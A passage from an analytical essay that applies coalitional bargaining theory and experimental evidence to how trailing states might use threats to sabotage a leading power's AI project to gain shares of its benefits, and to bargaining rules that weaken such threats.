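Spoilers get less from many small producers than from one large one, because some coalitions that include a spoiler also include producers, and the spoiler's threat would destroy its own partners' output. For example, if half the project's value went to an ally of the leader with no sabotage capacity of its own, a single spoiler would get a third of the total instead of half, and the leader and its ally would also get a third each.

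With many producers, the factor in the last row is squared because the loss from carrying out a threat both weakens the threat and reduces the number of coalitions in which it is worth making. The same punishment could therefore deter a spoiler less effectively when there is only one leader.

The regulators also differ from trailing powers in that they can reliably block a project by refusing to sign something, while sabotage may fail. The formula gives equal weight to all coalitions of the same size, so a partnership between the leader and its main rival against a close ally counts as much as one between the leader and the ally against the rival.

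Everyone always reaches an agreement in this theory. If talks with each of three spoilers instead had an independent 5 percent chance of ending in sabotage, the chance that at least one of them wrecked the project would be 14 percent.

### The race for an independent capacity

Suppose A and B can at first wreck the project only together, and each can build a capacity that works without the other. The shares of the leader, A and B would be:

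| | B needs A | B can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| A needs B | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 50, 0, 50 |
| A can act alone | 50, 50, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

Building an independent capacity raises a trailing power's share by 33.3, whether or not the other trailing power builds one. If only A builds one, B's share falls to zero, because A no longer needs B's help and the leader no longer gains by winning B over. So B has a reason to build its own even if it was content with its original share of one sixth.

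Each new spoiler takes part of its share from the earlier ones, which leads to waste. Suppose a state without any capacity can build an independent one for 22 units. The first state to do so gets 50 and has 28 left after building it. A second gets 33.3 and a third gets 25, so both still gain. A fourth would get only 20 and stays out. The leader then has 25, and each of the three spoilers has 3 left. They have spent 66 units, almost two thirds of what the project is worth, on capacities that none of them uses. The first state would have been better off if it could have kept the others from copying it.

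Sharing the technology, or even showing that it works, could therefore hurt a trailing power. In the model, a state with an independent capacity has some reason to support the leader's efforts to stop others from acquiring one.

### When does a bloc help its members?

If A and B can each wreck the project alone, together they get two thirds by bargaining separately but only half by bargaining as a single player. If they can wreck it only by acting together, forming a bloc raises their combined share from a third to a half.

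Economists call the first case the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues's *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* derives it from a different extension of Nash's solution. In their theory, forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but it can be profitable in other situations. If every trailing power has a veto, two that form a bloc are left with one veto between them, whereas forming a bloc creates a veto if no single power has one.

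Ilya Segal's *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (2003) gives a general condition for solutions like Shapley's. Two players gain by merging if the other players reduce their complementarity, which is how much more the two are worth together than apart. When A and B need each other to spoil the project, they are strong complements against the leader. Once one of them joins the leader's side, adding the other contributes nothing, because the project is already safe.

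This is probably closer to the middle powers' position than the case with two vetoes. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers acting alone can't pressure a superpower into halting, and proposes an international agreement through which they could do it together. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also recommends coalitions, but as a way for these countries to build influence by combining complementary strengths, because she thinks they can't achieve AI independence.

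A bloc of middle powers would also affect the leader's main rival. Suppose one trailing power, perhaps China, could wreck the project alone, while two middle powers could do so only together. The leader and China would get 41.7 each and the middle powers 8.3 each. As a bloc, the middle powers would get 33.3, twice their previous total, and the leader and China would each fall to 33.3. So China might oppose such a bloc even if it targeted only the United States.

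### Buying off one power

The leader could also pay one trailing power to give up its capacity. This works well if A and B can only carry out sabotage together, because B is harmless without A. The leader's share then rises from 66.7 to 100 before it pays A, and B gets nothing. A gives up 16.7, so any payment between 16.7 and 33.3 leaves both A and the leader better off.

Such offers can also break up a bloc. Suppose A and B have agreed to bargain together and split their 50 equally. The leader can offer A 30 to leave, which is 5 more than A would get in the bloc and leaves the leader with 70 instead of 50. B could offer A 35 of the bloc's 50 to stay, keeping 15, but the leader could then raise its offer or turn to B. A bloc that expects this needs a way to bind its members, such as a treaty with penalties or a joint programme that no member can run without the others.

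If either A or B can wreck the project alone, the leader has nothing to gain by buying off A. The leader's share would rise by only 16.7, from 33.3 to 50, while A would give up 33.3. B would gain the other 16.7 without paying anything. In the example with China, paying one of the two middle powers to disarm would raise the leader's share by only 8.3, the same amount the middle power gave up, and China would also gain 8.3.

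A state that trades away its spoiler capacity also has to trust the leader to keep providing what it promised in return. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes an extreme version, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that the middle power would have no recourse if the winner didn't.

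Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea use a different kind of leverage while it lasts. The United States needs their help to beat China, so they could ask for guarantees of their autonomy in exchange. Under the proposed deal, they would cooperate economically and not attack American data centres. The proposal acknowledges a pessimistic view that the United States would have to make itself literally unable to attack them, even if it retrained its AI or built a new one. But a middle power that contributes to the leader's project can offer more than a promise not to sabotage it.

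### If coalitions can only walk away

In some theories, the harm a coalition can do matters much less. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) keeps Nash's product rule but allows groups to leave the talks. As in Nash's theory, each individual's gain is its share minus its disagreement payoff. A coalition's outside option only rules out deals that all its members could improve on by leaving. The solution is the remaining deal with the largest product of gains. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) had earlier derived the same rule from a model in which randomly chosen players make proposals. The two theories differ when a coalition's own options depend on what smaller groups inside it could do.

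Suppose three states can produce 100 together by sharing AI research. A and B can produce 60 without the third state, C, but no other pair, and no state alone, can produce anything. Vohra and Ray's rule gives each state a third, because A and B would get only 30 each by leaving. If A and B could produce 80, they could get 40 each by leaving, which is more than an equal split gives them. The rule then gives 40 to one of them and 30 each to the other two states. The state with 40 has no reason to leave, and its potential partner would gain nothing by leaving alone. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula gives A and B 46.7 each and C only 6.7, and it would give A and B more than C even if they could produce just 60.

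The difference is larger for sabotage. Ray and Vohra explain in an earlier version of *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024) that a coalition's threat is only the payoff it can secure for its own members and implies nothing about the payoffs of others. A and B secure nothing for themselves by wrecking the leader's project. If wrecking it would leave them even slightly worse off and they aren't committed to doing it, they have no reason to carry out the threat, so the leader keeps its 100. A joint sabotage programme would not improve their terms, though a joint AI programme would if it was good enough to make leaving attractive.

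Which theory fits better depends mostly on whether states can commit to threats. If they can, Harsanyi's approach accounts for leverage that Vohra and Ray's leaves out. Otherwise, a coalition's threat to leave is believable only when leaving would benefit its members, which is how Vohra and Ray treat it.

Vohra and Ray's theory also allows for deals that fail, whereas Kohlberg and Neyman assume efficiency, though they accept that other models are conceivable. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries could all gain by controlling pollution together, but each would rather leave and benefit from the other two's efforts, as long as those two kept cooperating. To keep all three in, the agreement would have to give them about 1 percent more in total than it produces, so one country stays out.

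An agreement among several states to give up sabotage could fail in the same way. If two trailing states disarmed and the leader relaxed its defences, a third might do better by staying out of the agreement and keeping its capacity for sabotage.

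## Do those who can do more harm get better terms in practice?

In Nash's model, a side's share rises by one unit for every two units that the gap between the two fallbacks moves in its favour. Economists have tested this prediction on students and online workers who bargain over small sums. Nobody can measure the fallbacks of two governments, so the evidence on states is less direct, mostly counts of how often military threats win concessions.

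### How people use a better fallback

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money. If a pair failed to agree, each person received a fallback payment of between 5 and 45 percent of the sum. Both people knew both fallbacks. When either fallback changed, people's shares responded only about half as much as the theory predicts. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain the shortfall, but risk aversion couldn't.

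In a second experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks by encoding words into numbers, at 15 pence a word. Pairs then bargained over £10. Some made a single pair of simultaneous demands, as in Nash's 1953 model, and others exchanged offers freely for two minutes. In about a quarter of pairs, one person had earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have lost money by accepting an even split. Among pairs that reached a deal, the response to the fallbacks, as a percentage of what the theory predicts, was:

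| | Both fallbacks below half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 25% | 72% |
| Free exchange of offers | 68% | 87% |

Only the 87 percent figure was statistically compatible with a full response. People's tendency to split the money evenly seems to explain much of the pattern. When neither person's fallback was more than half the money, people split it evenly in 54 percent of deals reached by simultaneous demands and 42 percent of deals reached by exchanging offers. When one person's fallback was more than half, those shares were only 5 and 8 percent.

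Pairs also often failed to agree, even though every pair could gain from a deal and knew both sides' fallbacks. The failure rate was 38 percent when they made simultaneous demands and 20 percent when they exchanged offers.

If states behaved like these people, sabotage capacity could be worth more than Nash's model predicts. Without sabotage, the leader in the running example has a fallback of 80, so it would reject an even split. The stronger sabotage capacity lowers the fallbacks to 36 and 0, which makes an even split acceptable to both sides. The trailing power would then get about 38 with the 68 percent response from the table, or about 45 with the 25 percent response, instead of the 32 that Nash's model predicts. But two students may feel much more pressure to split £10 evenly than a superpower would feel to share its gains with a rival.

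If the trailing power carried out its threat whenever talks failed, the average value of the stronger capacity would fall from 20 units to 15.2 at a 20 percent failure rate and to 10.9 at 38 percent.

### Threats that would hurt both sides

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, let one person in each pair, the threatener, make the fallbacks worse, which nobody could do in the experiments above. The 742 people, recruited online, bargained over 100 tokens, with fallbacks of between 30 and 60 tokens each. If talks failed, the threatener could cut the other person's payoff to 0 and their own to 9. Nothing bound the threatener to do this, and the pair had no future dealings to protect, so a purely selfish person would never have carried out the threat.

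Of the people who had the option to threaten, 85 percent never used it in 11 rounds. Threateners got better terms on average when they reached a deal. Across all rounds, however, they earned no more than people in the same position who couldn't threaten, and their opponents lost about 2.5 tokens.

The threateners' gains were cancelled out because some of them carried out the threat, at great loss to themselves, and because the threat pushed people into bad deals. Agreements became more common in rounds where the fallbacks added up to more than 100, which meant the pair would have done better without a deal, but not in rounds where a deal would have benefited both.

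In the rounds most relevant to a trailing power, the threatener had a fallback of 30 and its opponent had 60. In the version of the experiment where the threatener could visibly activate the destructive option during the talks, it earned on average 6.7 tokens more than without the option, and its opponent earned 9.8 less. For a binding threat, Nash's model predicts a gain of 19.5, which is half the difference between the 60 tokens the opponent would lose if the threat were carried out and the 21 the threatener would lose. The threat in the experiment was not binding, and it produced about a third of that gain. When the threatener had the option but could not visibly activate it, the gain was 1.8, too small to distinguish from chance.

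Fear may explain why an empty threat had any effect. In most cases, people greatly overestimated how often others would carry it out and expected anger to be the main reason. Opponents who saw the threatener activate the option raised their offers by about 8 tokens. A government might likewise overestimate a rival's willingness to attack, but it might also dismiss a threat that the rival would carry out.

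### Arming before the talks

A trailing state would have to pay for its sabotage capacity before it could use it in bargaining. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave people a similar choice. Each person divided a few units between defence and a joint fund, and the pair then bargained over the fund. If they couldn't agree, a lottery gave the whole fund to one of them, and spending more on defence improved a person's odds. Most people spent more on defence than the theory predicts for a risk-neutral person. Many also compromised when the lottery would have paid better.

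The race between sabotage and hardening in the running example might therefore waste more than the 10 units calculated earlier. Clarke and Sopher also cite a review of 30 contest experiments in which people consistently spent too much.

In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), people who failed to agree had to fight for a prize by buying effort, which cost one side more than the other. In the more unequal version, with costs of 2 and 7, a fight is in theory worth about 60 percent of the prize to the stronger side and 5 percent to the weaker. A settlement saves the remaining 35 percent. Nash's rule divides this equally, so the stronger side ends up with 78 percent of the prize and the weaker with 22 percent.

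When people made their own demands and reached a deal, the weaker side often got almost all of the saving, or close to 40 percent of the prize. So the weaker side again did better than Nash's model predicts. But the two sides also fought more often when they were more unequal. When the experimenters instead proposed Nash's division for both sides to accept or reject, inequality had no significant effect on how often people fought. A mediator might therefore be particularly useful between states of very different strength.

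More destructive weapons can also discourage fighting. In Smith, Houser and colleagues' *The Costs of Conflict*, people bought arms and then chose between a settlement and a fight. When larger arsenals made fights more destructive, they cooperated nearly a third more often than when the destruction was fixed. Miettinen (2019) likewise found that people disagreed less often when escalating a conflict cost more. These results fit poorly with those of Heinicke and colleagues, who found that the threat of destruction produced no more useful deals. One possible reason is that only one side in their study held the threat, and carrying it out was irrational.

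### Deterring an attack and extracting a share

A state can use its capacity to do harm to deter, by threatening to retaliate if another state attacks, or to compel, by threatening harm unless another state gives something up or changes its behavior. A trailing power that uses threats to seek part of the leader's gains from AI is trying to compel. Iran's 2026 threat against the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi was an attempt to deter.

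Nash's model treats threats that deter and threats that compel alike, because both work by changing what each side gets if bargaining fails. In practice, compelling is probably harder. A state that gives in to a demand has to hand something over in public and may expect more demands, while a deterred state does nothing and can say it never planned to attack. A threat to retaliate is also easier to believe, because most governments would want to hit back after an attack.

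Successful deterrence is hard to observe, since an attack that never came might never have been planned. It is also little evidence of whether the same weapons could win concessions, because a state might be safe from invasion for decades and still be unable to get anything from its neighbours.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is harder to classify. Its supporters call it deterrence, which is accurate if a rival hasn't yet begun the dangerous project. If the rival has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, a demand to stop is closer to compellence.

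### How often military threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), by the political scientist Todd Sechser, catalogs 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. In an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser noted that states usually make such threats against much weaker opponents, but that the threats often fail.

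He argues that a small state may resist a powerful one because it fears that yielding would give it a reputation for weakness and lead to further demands. The powerful state could make up for this by demanding less, but it often doesn't know how much the target cares about its reputation, so it may ask for too much and be refused.

These failures don't directly test the half-net-harm rule. In Nash's model, a stronger threatener demands more, and every threat works because both sides have full information. A high failure rate is therefore evidence against the full-information assumption, but it doesn't show how large a share successful threateners receive. The dataset also leaves out concessions that weak states make before being threatened. If the strongest states often get their way without making a threat, the recorded threats will make strength look less useful than it is.

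### Do nuclear weapons help?

Nuclear weapons can do more harm than any others, so they should be the best case for the model. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, used the dataset and found that nuclear states' demands were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. In the same issue of *International Organization*, Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* reported that the state with the larger arsenal usually does better in a crisis between nuclear powers.

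The two studies measured different things:

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 military demands | 20 crises between nuclear powers, counted as 52 observations |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | The target gives in to the demand | The state achieves its basic goals in the crisis |
| Success rate | 20% with nuclear weapons, 32% without | About 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller |

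Kroenig's definition of success includes states that only wanted to keep what they had, so his result mixes deterrence with compellence. His 52 observations also overlap, because he counted each crisis from both sides and some crises involved several states, so they provide less evidence than 52 separate cases would. But Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly studied demands on states without nuclear weapons, so their results provide little evidence about a contest between two nuclear powers.

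Kroenig's explanation is close to the logic of net harm. He argues that a state can take more risk in a crisis if it would suffer less in a nuclear war. By this reasoning, a trailing power is at a disadvantage if its sabotage would bring heavy retaliation from a stronger leader.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat is more likely to compel if the threatener could seize what it wants by force, or if it would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they destroy what they hit and using them brings enormous political and military repercussions. Sabotaging an AI programme doesn't meet the first condition either, although stealing a model could give the trailing state part of what it wants. Sabotage might come closer to meeting the second, since a covert cyber attack could bring the attacker far less severe repercussions than a nuclear strike.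 Cyber sabotage could therefore be more useful than nuclear weapons for compelling a rival, even though it does much less harm.

### North Korea

North Korea is probably the best real example of a poor state that has bargained for decades with a capacity to do harm. Its artillery could hit Seoul long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs, but expected that a war would cause huge casualties. The two countries made a deal instead, the first of several attempts to trade limits on the programme for aid:

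| | What North Korea offered | What it was to receive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A freeze at Yongbyon | Two power reactors worth about $4.6 billion, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was finished | The freeze lasted about eight years; nobody finished the reactors |
| 2007 | Disabling Yongbyon and declaring its nuclear programmes | Up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid, and steps towards normal relations | North Korea received much of the aid; talks broke down over inspections |
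| 2012 | A halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and to enrichment at Yongbyon | 240,000 tonnes of food aid | The deal collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch |
| 2019 | Dismantling Yongbyon | Relief from the main UN sanctions, as North Korea demanded | No agreement |

American aid to North Korea was modest, totaling a little over $1.3 billion between 1995 and 2008 (Mark Manyin and Mary Beth Nikitin, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, Congressional Research Service, 2014). More than half was food, some of which the United States would probably have given for humanitarian reasons anyway. South Korea and China also gave a great deal of aid, for several reasons of their own.

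North Korea's weapons were fairly cheap. South Korean officials estimated in 2012 that the nuclear and missile programmes had cost roughly $3 billion since 1998. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads.

Sanctions have cost North Korea far more than it received in American aid. After the UN tightened them in 2016 and 2017, the country's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018, according to South Korea's trade agency. That drop in annual exports is nearly twice all the American aid from 1995 to 2008, although lost exports aren't the same as lost income. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. Years of isolation also kept out foreign investment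 and technology, a loss that is harder to measure.

The half-net-harm rule predicts much larger payments. If a war cost South Korea a year's output, about $1.8 trillion, and cost the North ten years' output, about $0.3 trillion, the net harm would be $1.5 trillion. Under the rule, the North would receive half of that, $750 billion. The 1994 offer to North Korea was worth less than a hundredth of that amount.

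This comparison is crude, because North Korea's rulers don't value their survival in dollars. They would probably lose power and their lives in a full-scale war, so the net harm might be small or even negative in their own terms. For the same reason, few people would believe a threat to start such a war over money, so North Korea may lack a binding threat.

Most of the aid tied to these deals also paid for limits on a weapons programme rather than rewarding a threat to use the weapons. The United States was paying North Korea to give up a capacity before it grew. As the programme advanced, North Korea could offer to limit it again, but the countries paying had more reason to doubt that it would keep its word.

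North Korea's nuclear programme looks much more successful as a deterrent. The same family still rules, and no one has invaded. But no one invaded in the four decades between the end of the Korean War and the first nuclear deal either, when the North had artillery and Chinese protection but no bomb. Nuclear weapons have probably made an attack less likely, though we can't tell from this case by how much. A government that values its survival above everything might think the weapons were worth the sanctions, but they would have been a terrible way to become richer.

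### What is different about AI

The stakes in AI could be much larger than in any of these cases. Anbarci and Feltovich found that moderate changes in the amount of money didn't affect their results, but we can't test in an experiment how people would bargain over the long-term future. A leader with more to gain could concede more for peace, but it could also spend much more on hardening and retaliation. A trailing power might be more willing to carry out its threat if it expected to lose everything otherwise.

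There may also be only one occasion to bargain. *The bargaining power of commitment* (Muñoz Herrera, 2015) reports that people in a laboratory game didn't see the value of threats in the first round, but learned to profit from them as the game went on. Governments might get no such practice before the leader's advantage becomes secure. They would also have less reason to carry out a threat for the sake of their reputation in later talks. However, a single occasion could make it easier for the leader to concede, because it would have less reason to fear further demands. If Sechser is right about why strong states' threats fail, this might make a threat over AI more effective than the historical record suggests.

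In most of these experiments, people knew both sides' fallbacks exactly, whereas states would have to guess whether sabotage would work and how the leading state would respond. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, found that people move towards equal splits when it is hard to tell who is in a strong position. That could help a trailing state with little real capacity for sabotage, provided the uncertainty didn't make the talks fail.

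Governments also contain factions that disagree and institutions that can block a deal. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) studies crises in which teams decide by voting, and its theory implies that the voting rule affects what a team does. A state behind in AI might therefore need to know who in the leading state's government can veto a concession, as well as how much harm it could do to that country as a whole.

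## Could other bargaining rules remove the reward for threats?

In the running example, the stronger sabotage capacity would raise the trailing power's share under Nash's rule from 12 to 32, so the trailing power has reason to spend up to 20 units on it. If both sides expected to use a rule that gave less weight to what happens when talks fail, the trailing power would gain less from the capacity and have less reason to build it. Bargaining rules can therefore differ in how much waste they encourage, whether or not they divide the gains justly.

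### Three rules and the weapons they encourage

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two sides that arm before they bargain. Each has land and labour that nobody can take away, and both claim another piece of land. Each decides how much labour to turn into weapons, which leaves less for production. As in Skaperdas's model, the two can't make a binding agreement to limit weapons, and more weapons improve a side's odds in a fight. But extra land brings diminishing returns, so both would rather divide the disputed land than fight over it.

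The rules they compare use two numbers for each side. The threat payoff is what the side expects from fighting. The ideal payoff is what it would get if the other side received just enough to prefer a settlement to a fight.

- Split the surplus: both sides gain the same amount over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice: both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: both sides get the same fraction of the way from their threat payoff to their ideal payoff.

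If the two sides are identical, every rule gives each side half of the land, so the rules differ only in how much the sides spend on weapons. The sides spend most under split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice, so both are best off under equal sacrifice. An extra weapon reduces its owner's output by the same amount under any rule, but it wins less land under equal sacrifice. Under that rule, threat payoffs affect the division only by changing the ideal payoffs. A side already has most of the land in its ideal outcome, so a little more or less land matters less to it there.

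If the two states can pay each other (transferable utility), however, all three rules give the same shares as Nash's, so changing the rule would not discourage threats. In the running example without sabotage, the ideal payoffs are 96 for the leader and 20 for the trailing power, and the fallbacks are 80 and 4. All three rules give shares halfway between the two, 88 and 12. With the stronger sabotage capacity, all three give 68 and 32.

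On a curved frontier the rules do differ. Take the earlier quarter circle, *x*² + *y*² = 100², with fallbacks of 50 for the leader and 20 for the trailing power. Suppose a threat would lower the leader's fallback to 40 and cost the trailing power nothing:

| Rule | Deal without the threat (leader, trailing power) | Deal with the threat | Trailing power's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 84.1, 54.1 | 80, 60 | 5.9 |
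| Nash | 80, 60 | 76.8, 64.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 79.4, 60.8 | 76.2, 64.7 | 3.9 |
| Equal sacrifice | 76.2, 64.8 | 73.8, 67.5 | 2.7 |

If the trailing power had to give up 3 units of its final payoff to build the capacity behind this threat, building it would be worthwhile under every rule except equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their proofs because it was hard to compare with the others, but in their simulations its results were closest to those of Kalai–Smorodinsky, as they are here.

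### When one side is much stronger

The same table shows why a leader might reject equal sacrifice. That rule rewards the threat least, but it gives the leader only 76.2 even if nobody makes a threat. Under "split the surplus," the leader gets 84.1 without the threat and 80 with it, so even when threatened it does better than it would under equal sacrifice with no threat.

Anbarci and colleagues found the same difficulty in numerical calculations where the two sides had different resources and technologies. Sometimes the two sides did not prefer the same rule, but only when these differences were substantial. Neither the split-the-surplus rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both sides. Equal sacrifice remained best for both if what they were contesting was important enough.

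These conditions support opposite conclusions about AI, because the United States has a large lead in computing power but the stakes may be enormous. We can't use the model to judge which matters more, because it describes a contest over land that either side could use, with weapons that seize land rather than destroy a rival's project.

### When peace makes trade possible

Trade can change which bargaining rule wastes the fewest resources. In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) consider two countries that put part of their resources into arms and then compete for everything that remains. If they fight, the winner takes it all but has nobody to trade with. If they settle, each uses its share to make a different product, and they trade.

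Suppose each country starts with 100 units. Their formulas give these results for two levels of gains from trade, where the percentages compare an even division followed by trade with one country owning everything:

| | Trade adds 41%: arms, final payoff | Trade adds 100%: arms, final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Split the surplus | 41, 83 | 0, 200 or 33, 133 |
| Nash | 37, 90 | 20, 160 |
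| Equal sacrifice | 31, 97 | 0, 200 |

When trade is valuable enough, the equal-sacrifice rule leads to complete disarmament. Each country's ideal outcome then leaves its partner with plenty of resources, because a poor partner would have little to sell. The partner gets more than it could expect from war, so the prospect of war no longer affects the ideal payoffs, and weapons bring no advantage in the talks. The split-the-surplus rule can also lead to disarmament at this level of trade, but it can instead lead to a costly arms race. If trade is more valuable still, only equal sacrifice leads to disarmament. Under Nash's rule, countries always have some reason to arm.

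This is encouraging for countries that supply something the leader needs, such as chips or the machines that make them. It is less encouraging if the leader expects AI to replace what its partners sell. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also assume that the countries start equal. Their ranking still holds under moderate inequality, but they don't know whether it holds when one country is too poor to arm as much as it wants. As in the earlier two-period model, war could still be attractive in a longer contest.

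### Paying for new ways to do harm

All these rules take the available weapons as given, but a state can also invent new ones. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor criticises the CoCo value for rewarding such inventions. The CoCo value gives the same shares as Nash's variable-threat model. Suppose someone invents a way to hurt you that costs them nothing to use, and you would pay $1,000 to avoid it. Under the CoCo value, they can demand $500 for leaving you alone. They never have to use the invention, and a more harmful one would earn them more.

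Diffractor blames the axiom that gaining options never makes a side worse off, which resembles one of Nash's 1953 axioms. The axiom fails in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Against a sensible opponent, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does better than one who could swerve.

Diffractor thinks the axiom fails to distinguish someone who chooses to make a threat from someone who has no choice. A leader might give up a lot to avoid damage from a machine that nobody could switch off, but that doesn't mean it should give up as much to a government that could leave the machine off.

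### Fallbacks a side would choose anyway

Diffractor proposes counting only fallbacks that each side would actually choose if talks failed, given what the other side was doing. The two sides then split the surplus over those fallbacks equally. In the running example, the trailing power wouldn't choose sabotage once talks had failed, so the fallbacks are 80 and 4, and the trailing power gets 12 however destructive its weapon is.

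Sabotage would still count if the trailing power had its own reason to carry it out, such as the earlier fear that the leader would take everything. The fallbacks would then be 36 for the leader and 0 for the trailing power, and the rule would give the trailing power 32. So the rule removes the reward for threats made only to win concessions, but a frightened state could still get better terms.

Diffractor acknowledges two big problems. The first is that several pairs of fallbacks may leave neither side wanting to change its choice. In a crisis like the game of chicken, the two states might end with 80 and 4 if the trailing power backs down, or with 60 and 20 if the leader does. An equal split of the surplus would then give the trailing power 12 or 30, respectively, so the two sides would argue about which fallback to use. They could let a coin toss decide who backs down, which would give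 the trailing power 21 on average, but the rule doesn't require a fair coin. The second problem is that it is unclear how to apply the rule to more than two sides, because what a coalition can achieve depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

One reader objected that a side chooses its whole policy in advance, and that a policy of carrying out threats may be rational if it leads others to give in. The same reader pointed out that sides might change their own preferences before bargaining. For example, a government could stir up public anger at the leading state until it really would prefer sabotage to backing down, and its threat would then count under the new rule. Another suggestion was to base the fallbacks on what actually happens when talks fail, but this can't be observed if two states always reach a deal.

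### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two sides, it works as follows:

1. Chance decides which side moves first.
2. That side expects the other to do whatever is best for itself. It chooses the action that leaves it the most after paying the other side just enough to do what is best for the two together.
3. The other side gets the rest of the largest total the two could produce.
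4. Each side's final share is its average over both possible orders.

In a simple version of the running example, the leader can only make payments, while the trailing power chooses between cooperating, doing nothing and sabotage:

| Trailing power's choice | Leader | Trailing power |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 98 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 80 | 4 |
| Sabotage | 36 | 0 |

Under the ROSE value, the option of sabotage makes no difference. Left to itself, the trailing power would do nothing and get 4, so the leader pays it 2 to cooperate, and the final shares are 96 and 4. The CoCo value would give the trailing power 32, and Diffractor's earlier rule would give it 12. Diffractor proved that in cases like this, where one side can only pay, the ROSE division is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that new ways to destroy value do not change the result.

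But the trailing power also gets almost nothing for cooperating, though its cooperation adds 16 units to the total. One reader gave the example of a baker with a loaf already made and only one buyer. The ROSE value would give the baker a cent, less than the ingredients cost. The baker should agree on a price before baking, and a trailing state should agree on terms before it contributes to the leader's project. A rule that rewards cooperation so little could leave such a state with few peaceful ways to improve its position.

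Diffractor concedes that the ROSE value also fails to stop conditional threats. A button that destroys the same amount whatever the other side does has no effect on the ROSE value, but a system that does damage only if the other side refuses to give in can still win concessions. An example would be an automated sabotage system that attacked unless the leader adopted certain policies. The reward depends on how much the threatener gains from the other side's compliance, not on how much harm the threat would do, so the threatener at least has less reason to make weapons as destructive as possible.

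### Refusing some of the time

A side can also discourage threats without persuading anyone to adopt a new rule. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. If a fair deal would give both sides 12 and no deal would give them 8, a side following this policy would refuse a deal that gave it 9 and the other side 14, but it could accept one that gave it 10 and the other side 11. The other side then gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks it deserves. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to any number of players, each with its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

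A later version has the victim of a threat give in at random, just rarely enough that the other side does better not to threaten. Suppose the leader regards a split of 88 for itself and 12 for the trailing power as fair, but the trailing power demands 32 and will carry out the stronger sabotage if refused. If the leader concedes with probability *p*, the trailing power expects 32*p*, because it gets 0 after sabotage. When *p* is below 12/32, or 37.5 percent, this is less than 12, so a trailing power that knows the leader's policy does better to accept 12.

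If it makes the threat anyway and means it, the leader pays a high price. Conceding just under 37.5 percent of the time, it expects about 0.375 × 68 + 0.625 × 36 = 48, compared with 68 if it simply gave in. It still does better than by always refusing, which would leave it with 36. Smaller demands are less costly to resist:

| Trailing power's demand | Highest chance of conceding | Leader's expected payoff | Leader's payoff if it always concedes |
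|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75% | 72 | 84 |
| 20 | 60% | 62.4 | 80 |
| 32 | 37.5% | 48 | 68 |
| 50 | 24% | 39.4 | 50 |

The leader can concede more often if it announces its policy before the trailing power builds the weapon. If building it costs 8 and the leader concedes with probability *p*, the trailing power expects 32*p* − 8, so building isn't worthwhile as long as *p* is below 62.5 percent. If the leader then faced a real threat, it would expect about 56. But if the trailing power might be bluffing and would keep 4 after a refusal, the leader has to concede less than 29 percent of the time to make the bluff unprofitable.

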